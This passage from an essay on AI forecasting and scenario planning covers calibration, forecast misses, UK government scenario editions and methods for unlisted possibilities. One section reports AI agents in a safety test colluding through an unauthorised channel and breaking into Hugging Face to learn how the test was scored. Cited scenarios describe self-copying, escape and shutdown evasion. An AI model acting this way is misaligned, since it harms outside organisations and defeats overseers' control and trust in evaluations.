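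Weather forecasters are often well calibrated, and they find out the next day whether they were right. People forecasting AI in 2030 or 2050 don't get that kind of practice, so the students and the energy forecasters are probably a better comparison for them.

### The fault-tree experiment

One reason for narrow ranges is that people hardly notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of failures, and those who saw the full diagram gave the seventh 7.8% on average.

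Other participants saw a diagram with three branches missing. Anything that belonged on those branches should now have gone into "all other problems".

| Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share participants gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

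The figures in the middle column are the sums of what the first group assigned to the missing branches. Participants raised the last category by far too little and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, although they could have named a flat battery if asked.

The researchers' explanation was that people overlook causes they aren't shown. Edward Hirt and John Castellan later proposed a different explanation in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988). Someone who sees no battery branch may reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. Part of the effect could therefore come from vague categories, and people may neglect the missing causes less than they seem to.

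AI scenario sets have vague categories too. A reader who sees no scenario for a stock market crash can file one under "progress slows" and feel that the set covers it, even though nothing in that scenario would help her prepare for a crash. The experiment tested only lists, but the same neglect seems likely to narrow numerical intervals as well, because a forecaster who cannot think of what would cause an extreme value will give that value little weight.

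### AI forecasts that were too slow

The best-documented case of an AI result falling outside a forecast range concerns MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for professional forecasts of several AI benchmarks. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a Google model reached 50.3% that month, which was outside the forecasters' 90% interval. They had not expected AI to solve half of the problems until 2025, so AI had made about four years of expected progress in one.

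The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, but they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the previous section, began in the same month as the MATH surprise, so its participants could have learned from that surprise while the tournament was running. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters still underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Evidently, people can know that an earlier forecast was too low without knowing how far to raise the next one.

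These later results are weaker evidence about how often outcomes fall outside forecasters' intervals. The gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came years before both groups' median dates, but missing a median does not show that the outcome fell outside either group's interval. The superforecasters gave what happened in AI an average probability of 9.7%, so it was near the edge of what they expected, but they had not ruled it out.

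Members of the Institute's newer panel disagreed more than their median forecasts suggest. The medians for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030. If that happens, the median forecast will look badly wrong even though many panel members will have been right.

Forecasts of general AI have also moved, although it is too early to tell whether the old ones were wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The median date for full automation of labour came 48 years closer, moving from 2164 to 2116. The wording of such questions alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the medians are less precise than single years suggest.

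Progress can also be faster than every scenario in a set. The OECD published four trajectories for AI progress in February 2026. If the fastest one starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, the 50% time horizon should have reached about four and a half hours by the month of publication. The measured figure was 12 hours, though part of the gap comes from METR revising its tests in the meantime. The trajectories are meant to describe 2030, and progress could still slow down and end up in the middle of the set, but a planner using them to track events would have found progress outside all four that month.

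### AI forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020.

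None of these predictions came with an interval. They failed as stated, but we can't know whether the speakers would have given a much later date a 5% or a 40% chance. The grading of *AI 2027* belongs in the same group, since the forecasters who wrote it found that events were moving more slowly than in the story and had said from the start that their median dates were later than the story's.

METR's trial of AI coding tools is a more careful example because people recorded their forecasts beforehand. Economists and machine-learning experts expected the tools of early 2025 to cut experienced developers' working time by nearly 40%, and developers in the trial expected a cut of about a quarter. As Sarma and colleagues note, the tools made the developers 19% slower, yet afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. These were point forecasts, so again nobody can say whether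 the result fell outside an interval. The trial does show that people can misjudge AI's effect on work they have just done themselves.

In the two lists of misses, forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly it would change things outside them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the obstacles to AI's effects lie largely outside the technology. But organised projects collected most of the forecasts that were too slow, while several of those that were too fast are famous remarks by confident individuals, remembered because they failed, so nobody can calculate from these lists which kind of error is more common.

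This pattern is a reason for planners to keep separate, wide ranges for capability and adoption. Someone who widened a single range for "AI progress" after the MATH result might have extended it only upwards, and would then have been less prepared for robotaxis arriving years late.

### The British range after two and a half years

The British Government Office for Science finished the first edition of its scenarios in January 2024 and published the second in June 2026. Both describe the most capable AI of 2030, so comparing them can show how well an imagined range holds up over time.

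| | Lowest capability in 2030 | Highest capability in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | Gradual improvement. Systems only respond to requests, under human oversight, and do not improve themselves. | An early AGI that acts without human input, including in the physical world, improves itself and sets its own goals. |
| Second edition | Systems automate many digital tasks but struggle with long, open-ended ones and cannot keep learning once in use. | Systems outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learn from mistakes and produce breakthrough insights. |

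The slow scenarios of 2026 are far less advanced than the top earlier scenario, an early AGI that improves itself. In them, AI still needs people to step in from time to time, can't fully automate AI research, and can control robots only for repetitive work in places such as factories.

The 2030 outcome can no longer fall at the low end of the original range, where the best AI merely answers requests, unless capabilities are somehow lost. According to the second edition, leading systems could already plan and carry out long tasks with little human help by mid-2026, about four years before 2030.

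Capabilities that scored in the middle of the scale in the first edition now score roughly at the bottom. "AI 'Wild West'", from the first edition, scored 3 out of 5 for capability, with systems that made convincing videos, cloned voices and wrote large amounts of disinformation. The scenario that replaced it, Open Frontier, scores only 1, yet its systems can run cyberattacks lasting weeks. Comparing the two editions by score alone would give the false impression that the Office now thinks less of AI's capabilities.

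The ability to handle long tasks has also moved from the top of the first edition's range to the slow scenarios of the second. In the first edition, near-AGI could work on the same task for days or weeks. In the second edition's slow scenarios, AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The measures differ, because an AI system may finish in an hour what takes a person a week, but both describe how large a job someone can hand over.

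AI in mid-2026 was still within the range the Office had set in 2023, and 2030 has not arrived, so this is not strictly a miss. But the bottom of the range was too low, and the range had to be moved less than halfway through the period it was meant to cover. The top moved less, from an early AGI to systems that beat experts at nearly everything. Some of the experts consulted for the first edition had thought even the early AGI implausible by 2030.

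The first edition did better on some events than on the general level. In "AI 'Wild West'", cheap and capable AI services from authoritarian states start to sell around the world in 2025. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors. But in "AI Disappoints", an investment bust in 2025 briefly causes a financial crisis, whereas in reality the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

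AI also kept improving as the Office had expected, but the main cause changed. The first edition listed continued improvement among the "more certain" trends and attributed it mainly to larger models with more data and computing power. By the second edition, the biggest recent gains had come from further training after a model's initial training, including training models to work through a problem before answering. A planner whose only signpost was model size could have concluded that progress was slowing when it was speeding up.

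### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, after exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

In this event, many AI agents worked together to attack an outside organisation without anyone telling them to, and the attack began inside a developer's own test. The table lists the closest passages in earlier scenarios.

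| Scenario | Closest passage | Date | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (British, first edition) | Agents take over other people's data and computing power to complete their tasks | Late 2020s | The agents are open-source and already released |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge (British, first edition) | Evaluators can't tell whether a system behaves well only because it recognises a test | Near 2030 | The system passes its tests and attacks nobody |
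| *AI 2027* | A safety team finds that a new system could hack into servers and copy itself if it ever escaped | January 2027 | The team describes an ability, and no escape takes place |
| Open Frontier (British, second edition) | Rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies, gather resources and avoid being shut down | By 2030 | Operators lose control of AI that is in use |
| Take-Off (British, second edition) | A leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server | 2029 or later | The system has hidden, lasting goals |

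The OECD's trajectories describe only what AI can do, so they cannot be scored on this event.

Judged on the first feature alone, the scenario writers anticipated the break-in. Two and a half years before it happened, the Government Office for Science described agents that pursue a goal by taking over other people's computers, causing damage as a side effect. Open Frontier, published a month before the break-in, also has the second feature. No scenario in the table has the third. Anyone who reads old scenarios after the event can find a match by choosing loose enough criteria, and here the result changes from a clear match to a miss if the setting counts.

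Timing is just as hard to judge. The break-in came earlier than the "late 2020s" given in the first edition and about half a year before the warning in *AI 2027*. But Open Frontier describes what has happened by 2030 without dating the first such incident, so one in 2026 does not contradict it. Augmented Growth, in the same edition, also mentions dangerous incidents before 2030 that led to better safety work.

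The missing setting would have mattered for policy. After describing its open-source agents, the first edition asks whether regulating the original developers will be enough, since others can adapt a system after its release. That question is sensible, but it focuses on what happens after release. A government that prepared for this scenario would have worked on tracking and shutting down released models, which would not have stopped an attack from inside a developer's test. In fault-tree terms, the scenario included "AI causes harm without permission" but lacked a branch for "during a safety test".

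### What the scored questions leave out

Very few predictions about AI have resolved yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only the questions that resolved by mid-2025. The other 78% of the tournament's questions, including those about human extinction, were still open. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy over thirty, because different causes may matter over the longer period.

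The tournament's resolved questions are also not a random sample of what could happen. Somebody had to think of each one, find a measure that would still exist on the closing date and write rules that left little room for argument. The questions therefore concern things like AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Test scores are convenient to predict because someone will publish them. Questions about whether people have lost influence over important decisions are rare because they are much harder to write.

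Several of the AI questions also depend on the same progress, so forecasts for mathematics, reading and general knowledge tend to fail together when AI improves faster than expected. Three misses may then be little more informative than one, and the calculation for twenty unrelated intervals would overstate the evidence about the forecasters.

A scored question can reveal a surprising value only on a scale that someone has already chosen. The 2021 forecasters learned that their range for MATH was too narrow because they had given a range that could be compared with the result. If nobody had asked about mathematics, the same leap in ability would not have counted as a miss. The count of misses therefore cannot measure how often something happens that nobody had thought to ask about. Someone could have answered all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions correctly and still had no idea that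 an AI test might end in a break-in at another company.

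## Whether scenario exercises widen what people consider

People's ranges are usually too narrow, and practitioners believe that working through several scenarios widens them. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of techniques, warns that people who don't think deeply and creatively about the future risk being surprised, and describes scenarios as running "from the expected to the wildcard". But Philip Tetlock, who later proposed deriving forecasting questions from scenarios, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that scenario exercises could lead experts to believe too many things at once.

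### Ranges and confidence

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their forecasts. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), the participants were MBA students who forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. There was no control group, so some of the widening could have come from thinking about the same question twice.

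Schoemaker explained this widening as one bias counteracting another. Overconfidence makes ranges too narrow, and the conjunction fallacy can make a detailed story persuasive enough that people widen them. If he is right, the wider range may be better even though people widened it for a bad reason. But how much they widen it would then depend on how persuasive the story is, and a vivid story can also lead people to widen a range that was already wide enough.

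In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a quantity, such as the world population or the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

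Phadnis and colleagues call these results contrary, but Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence in a forecast from uncertainty about which values are possible, and the two can rise together. Suppose someone who has hardly thought about how AI will affect jobs predicts 6% unemployment in 2035, with a range of 5% to 8%. After reading one story about slow adoption and another about mass lay-offs, she might widen her range to between 4% and 15% and still feel surer of her 6%, because she now has reasons for it. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, people's confidence rose whichever scenarios they read, but the number and type of scenarios affected their uncertainty.

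Seeing contrasting scenarios can also distort people's forecasts. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made more extreme and more confident forecasts from a scenario when they had also seen an opposite one. A forecast from one scenario should not depend on whether the forecaster has seen another. A reader who sees Slow Burn next to Take-Off in the British set may therefore expect less from AI in Slow Burn than its writers intended.

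People may not need stories to widen their ranges. Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, asked people to estimate the likelihood of values across a wide range of possible outcomes. The confidence intervals they gave afterwards were wider and better calibrated, but only when the values that first came to mind were similar to one another. A scenario workshop may work in the same way, and would then most help a team whose members all expect much the same future.

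### Believing too much at once

Tetlock sorted his experts into hedgehogs and foxes by how they thought. Hedgehogs interpreted events through one big idea. Foxes drew on many kinds of evidence and were comfortable with complexity, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound. Foxes were the better forecasters, partly because they learned more from surprises. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

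In scenario exercises, the same openness worked against foxes. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, Tetlock found that they risked becoming confused and giving alternatives probabilities that sum to more than 100%. Suppose a fox hears a good story for each speed of AI progress and gives slow progress 50%, continued progress 60% and rapid progress 40%. Only one of these can happen, but her total is 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 33%, 40% and 27%, which corrects the total but doesn't show which story persuaded her too much.

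A likely cause is unpacking, the tendency to judge an event more probable when someone lists its parts. In the support theory of Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), people judge an event by the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, which they call its support, compared with the support for the alternative:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

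Suppose "a serious AI accident by 2030" has a support of 2 and "no such accident" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of an accident is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. A facilitator then asks about an accident in a hospital, in a power grid or during a developer's tests. If each of these has a support of 1.5, their total is 4.5 and the judged probability rises to 4.5 ÷ 12.5 = 36%, even though the original phrase already covered all three. The fault-tree experiment in the previous section showed the same tendency in reverse, since causes lost most of their share when their branches were removed.

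The higher figure may be an improvement if the person had never thought about hospitals, since 20% may then have been too low. If she had already taken them into account, the list may have led her to count them twice. The facilitator can reduce this second problem by unpacking the alternative as well, for example by listing ways hospitals and regulators might prevent an accident. Insisting that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100% also helps. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a four-year forecasting project whose training in scenario development taught this rule along with drivers and best and worst cases.

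### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people with more knowledge of the subject, in workshops at three American transport agencies. Company executives, government planners and others judged which roads, railways and ports would be worth funding over the next 30 years. Each expert made recommendations before seeing any scenario. At the first two agencies, experts made recommendations again after working on one scenario, and a third time after hearing from the groups that had worked on the others.

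At a state transport department, the experts changed 55% of their 343 recommendations, or their confidence in them, between the first and last questionnaires. At an ocean port, the figure was 69% of 285. But average confidence at the port stayed at 81%, so increases and decreases cancelled out.

The direction of the changes depended partly on the scenario. At the port, 47% of changed judgments became more favourable to an investment after experts worked on a single scenario. The share was 63% when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% overall. Phadnis and colleagues note that the scale may partly explain this difference, because someone who is already certain can't become more confident.

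At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to fund specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure. After the experts worked with several scenarios, the share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

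The 351 pairs of answers are weaker evidence than they appear. The statistical test treated them all as independent, even though each expert supplied 13 of them. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds.

The main results concern different quantities:

| Research | Participants | What the researchers measured | Result |
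|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Width of the ranges around forecasts | Wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | Confidence in forecasts | Higher after any scenario |
| Tetlock | Political experts | Probabilities of competing outcomes | Totals above 100%, especially among foxes |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Recommendations and confidence in them | Many changes, but the same average confidence |

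Only the two results on confidence conflict, perhaps because their participants differed. Almost any story gives a student with no view on Chicago's murder rate a reason for her forecast, while a port executive already has plenty of reasons for his. The other results are compatible, since scenarios can lead the same person to give a wider range, judge several outcomes too likely and change a recommendation. None of these measures shows how many new futures people thought of, which would most directly test what practitioners claim.

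### Looking for missing causes

In some techniques, people supply causes they have left out instead of judging a finished story. One is the wild card, an unlikely event with large consequences that a facilitator adds to a scenario. Suppose the benefits office from the matrix exercise is in the Reliable tools scenario, and its AI agents have worked well for three years. A court then orders the supplier to withdraw its model because of how it obtained the training data. The team has to decide what the office would do the next morning. The court case may never happen, but working through it shows the team that the office depends on one supplier, which would be just as dangerous in a bankruptcy or a cyberattack.

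In a premortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. The team might be told, "It is 2030, and the government is trying to rehire the caseworkers it dismissed in 2028. What happened?" Everyone writes down reasons privately before the group discusses them. People who doubt the plan don't have to convince their colleagues that failure is likely, because the exercise starts from the assumption that it happened. But imagining the failure may make it seem more likely. A team should therefore collect the reasons first and estimate probabilities later, using a list of outcomes that includes success.

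A facilitator can also start with an outcome outside everyone's range and work backwards. If a group expects AI to do between 10% and 50% of office work in 2030, the facilitator might ask how the figure could be 1%. Insurers might refuse to cover AI agents, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. If one ordinary event would be enough to cause the outcome, the range was probably too narrow. If every route to it needs several unlikely events, the group has a reason to keep its range, and it can use the first step of each route as a signpost.

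Someone in the group may already have an answer that the others don't expect. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and organisers can ask those whose answers are furthest from the median to explain them. Suppose 19 of 20 experts think there is less than a 5% chance that an AI agent will escape from a safety test next year, and one says 60%. The median would hide that answer. The outlier may have misread the question, or may know that the computers used for testing are badly isolated. Organisers should ask for reasons before showing anyone the median, because some outliers will move towards it without explaining why they disagreed.

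### Moves that no author wrote

In a role-play exercise, each participant plays one actor, such as a government or an AI company, and pursues that actor's aims. A facilitator describes the situation, the players choose their moves, and an adjudicator decides the result. The next round starts from that result.

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, argues that participatory methods, including role-play, may be the most promising way to explore AI futures if they are realistic and draw on data and several disciplines. He criticizes the alternatives because fiction has to entertain and tends to give AI a body, while surveys show what experts think but not why. Avin's work led to Intelligence Rising, a role-play about AI, so he has a stake in the method. RAND has its own exercises, called Day After AGI.

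The advantage of a game over a storyline is that no single person controls all the characters. An author writing about two competing AI companies might have both speed up. In a game, the person playing the smaller company has hours to look for a way to win. He might hire the leading company's safety staff, ask a court to stop its next release, or offer his own models to a foreign government. The person playing the leading company then has to respond to a move she did not choose.

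A game can therefore show that a move is available and that someone in that position might think of it. It gives little evidence of how often real leaders would make the move, because only a few people play each game and they don't live with the results. The adjudicator's imagination also limits the game, because any move he wrongly rules impossible disappears from the story. Organisers should keep a list of rejected moves, since it records what they believe cannot happen.

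### Language models as scenario writers

Language models can write scenarios quickly, but someone still has to decide what goes into them. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, on the future of recycling. Two groups each chose one direction, such as cheap or expensive energy, for each of seven themes. There were 288 possible combinations. ChatGPT 3.5 then turned each group's choices into a story while the managers listened to a presentation.

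Both groups had chosen a future in which people recycle products and materials as much as possible. The prompts specified this, so ChatGPT was unlikely to describe a future in which recycling fails. Much of the opening of one story restates the prompt in smoother prose. Today's models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5, but given the same instructions, they would leave out the same futures. The managers might have learned more by asking the model what their seven themes had missed.

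A further worry is that many organisations will consult the same few models and receive similar scenarios. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, cites reassuring research on forecasting, in which help from language models made people's forecasts 23% more accurate without making them less diverse. This may not hold for scenarios, because forecasters answer a question someone has already written, while scenario writers have to decide which questions matter. For example, ten ministries could give different probabilities for the same four futures and all overlook a fifth.

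To check for this, someone could ask several models and several groups of people for fifty scenarios each, then count how many of the scenarios really differ. Two stories with different company names but the same ending should probably count as one. The count needs a definition of "different", which *Polyscene* provides.

### Searching for different endings

*Polyscene*, released in October 2026, treats scenario writing as a search for diverse plans and does not rely on a language model. An analyst first describes the starting situation, the events that could change it, the conditions each event requires, and what each actor wants. The analyst also sets a maximum number of events and chooses the drivers, the facts whose final values distinguish scenarios.

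A solver then searches the possible sequences of events and keeps those that meet four criteria:

- The sequence is plausible if each actor has a reason to act and the events are causally connected.
- It is consistent if it never combines facts that the analyst has declared incompatible.
- It is relevant if something the organisation cares about ends up different.
- It is challenging if the drivers don't all end as the organisation expected.

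The program returns one sequence for each ending it can reach, where an ending is a combination of driver values. The set's diversity score is the number of different endings, or zero if any two scenarios share an ending. The program doesn't rank scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

One case study used 15 drivers, one for each pair among six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States), recording whether the two were at war. These drivers allow 32,768 combinations of war and peace. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight endings. Five pairs were at war in at least one ending. Three of those pairs (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States) fought within five years of that start date, and none of the other ten pairs did.

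If someone had picked five of the 15 pairs at random, the chance of including all three wars would have been only about 2%. But the program's starting data, drawn mostly from news reports, already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and those seven include all three wars. Simply listing those seven would have done nearly as well. The search narrowed them to five, which is useful but much less impressive than the 2% figure suggests. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test.

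The scenarios' endings were more accurate than the events leading to them. In the scenario that ends with war between only Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but the United States struck first in June 2025. The limit on the number of events also mattered, because the program needed seven events to reach a future in which that war and the Russia-Ukraine war were under way at the same time, as they were in June 2025.

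A second case study looked at disruptions to shipping. For the Suez Canal, the program generated a future in which container ships avoid the route, as they did from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed at Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers. The researchers suggest that including more events could produce such stoppages, but even seven events still produced three endings. For the Panama Canal, the model contained no railway, so the program could not generate a future in which cargo crosses the country by train, as the shipping company Maersk's did in 2024.

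*Polyscene* can find combinations that a workshop would overlook, but only among events that someone has already described. If an analyst in 2025 had specified that AI agents could attack other companies only after the agents were released, the program would never have produced a pre-release attack like the Hugging Face break-in, however many events it combined.

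## Giving weight to possibilities nobody has listed

No matter how a team searches for futures, it will miss some, and it has to decide how much probability to give them. The 2030 bins in the section on probabilities included a 5% catch-all, but the method provides no basis for choosing 5% rather than 1% or 30%.

### Something else

Ordinary probability theory requires a complete list of possible outcomes, because their probabilities must add up to 100%. The statistician George Barnard made this point to L. J. Savage in a discussion published in 1962, which the Error Statistics blog has reprinted in several posts, including *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Savage answered that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else" (*G.A. Barnard*, 2015). He thought this would work as long as people could honestly tell themselves that something else was rather improbable. Another statistician, Dennis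 Lindley, was happy to give the other hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance" (*G.A. Barnard*, 2017).

Even after giving the catch-all a probability, a person who wants to update on evidence has to say how likely that evidence would be under each hypothesis, but nobody can say what to expect if "something else" is true.

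Suppose the AI agents in the benefits office suddenly start rejecting far more claims. Officials give a 60% chance to a faulty update, 30% to tampering and 10% to something else. They then learn that the increase began exactly at midnight, which they consider 10% likely after a faulty update and 2% likely after tampering. The table shows how their conclusions depend on the probability they make up for a midnight start if the cause is something else.

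| Assumed chance of a midnight start under "something else" | Faulty update | Tampering | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 52% | 5% | 43% |

In both rows, a faulty update is ten times as likely as tampering. The officials can therefore compare the explanations they have listed, but they can't say how likely any of them is. Barnard held a similar view, and he also warned that a probability calculated with unspecified alternatives can't be compared with one from another experiment.

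Savage's condition, that "something else" is improbable, may not hold either. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of biology that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. Darwin, for example, thought that features of a parent's body directly caused the matching features in its offspring. He did not consider that both might have a common cause in inherited material. If such failures are normal, eliminating every rival on a list is weak evidence for the theory that remains. Jellema (2022) applies this to criminal trials in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, arguing that a court should not consider guilt proven if it has good reason to think there are plausible scenarios nobody has imagined.

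Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all has a clear meaning. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that "none of the above" must mean the rest of a larger set of possibilities, and that a person who can't describe the missing possibilities has no obvious access to that set. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and treats each discovery as a finer division of something the person had already allowed for. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can have beliefs about vague propositions, but do not think it obvious that rationality requires a catch-all.

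For a planner, the more pressing problem is how to choose the catch-all's probability. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that bases it on a person's past experience of overlooking things. A ministry could do this by checking how often events fell outside its earlier scenario sets, if it has kept enough of them.

### Kinds seen only once

With a long record of similar cases, there is a simple way to estimate how often something new will turn up. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

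chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of cases

Suppose a regulator has recorded 40 AI incidents, and six of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6 ÷ 40 = 15%.

The regulator can see why this works by taking each incident out of the record in turn and asking whether it would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 39. Only the six one-off incidents would have looked new, which is 15% of the record.

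An obvious way to estimate the probability of each kind is to divide its count by the total, but this gives zero probability to kinds that have not appeared yet. Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* gives the example of someone who logs the first thousand birds in a garden and sees 30 species. If those species' shares add up to 100%, the estimated chance that the next bird is a nightingale is zero, even if nightingales occasionally visit but have not yet been logged.

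*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a set of teaching notes, tests the method by drawing 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. In five trials, 84 to 96 of the numbers drawn appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next number would be new ranged from 84% to 96%. The true chance was between 90% and 91% each time, because 92 to 98 of the thousand numbers had already appeared.

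An estimate from 40 incidents is much rougher. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the method's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 40 incidents, this gives a typical error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 5% or 25% rather than the regulator's estimate of 15%.

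The method also assumes that all the cases come from the same stable source. Sridharan and Johnson, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, describe this as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back before the next draw. AI incidents don't come from a stable source, because developers keep changing the systems. If most of the 40 incidents involved chatbots and the next one involves agents that run for days, the old record may be a poor guide to it.

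Another assumption is that the cases are independent. According to the teaching notes, this fails for animals that travel in herds or swarms. Suppose 20 of the 40 reports came from a single flaw in one popular model. If the regulator counts those 20 as one incident, it has 21 incidents, seven of them one-offs, and the estimate rises from 15% to 33%.

The estimate depends just as much on the regulator's categories. The Hugging Face break-in was not the first of its kind if the category is "AI acts without permission", but it may have been if the category is "AI attacks another company during a safety test". Finer categories leave more of them with only one incident, which raises the estimate. If a regulator fixes its categories in advance, it can use the method to decide how many investigators to keep free for unfamiliar incidents. The method can't estimate how bad a new kind of incident will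 be, and it doesn't help with events that happen only once, such as the arrival of AGI.

### When the list grows

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for awareness growth, which happens when someone discovers a possibility that was missing from their list. To make room for the new possibility, they reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

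Suppose an official expects that the first serious attack by AI agents on an outside company will come either from released agents acting on their own (A, 60%) or from agents that criminals direct (B, 40%). She then realises that it could also come from agents inside a developer's test (C) and gives this 20%. The other two now share the remaining 80%:

A = 60% × 0.8 = 48%

B = 40% × 0.8 = 32%

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If the official later rules out C, A and B return to 60% and 40%. The rule gets its name because it resembles ordinary Bayesian learning run backwards. It doesn't determine how much probability she should give C in the first place.

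In an earlier working paper, Karni and Vierø (2010) distinguish between discovering a new consequence and discovering a new way to act. Columbus discovered a new consequence, because he could not have included an unknown continent among the possible results of his voyage. Physicists discovered a new way to act when they found that a nuclear chain reaction could produce explosions and electricity, which people already knew about. The official's discovery is more like the physicists', since she had already thought of an attack but missed one way it could happen.

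Steele and Stefánsson object that discovering a new possibility can change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning his surprise party. He hadn't thought of this, and it should make an affair less likely compared with friendship. Similarly, if nineteenth-century physicists had learned of Einstein's special theory of relativity, they would have had to reconsider whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

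The same can happen when a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely. Suppose a cinema-goer is unsure whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language might be simple or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

The official may be in a similar position. If she thought of C because she had read that agents in tests take over computers without being told to, that report also makes A more likely relative to B. She would then be ignoring relevant evidence if she kept the ratio at three to two.

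Steele and Stefánsson would keep the rule for discoveries that have no bearing on how the old possibilities compare. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that even this can't be made to work, using two examples with the same structure:

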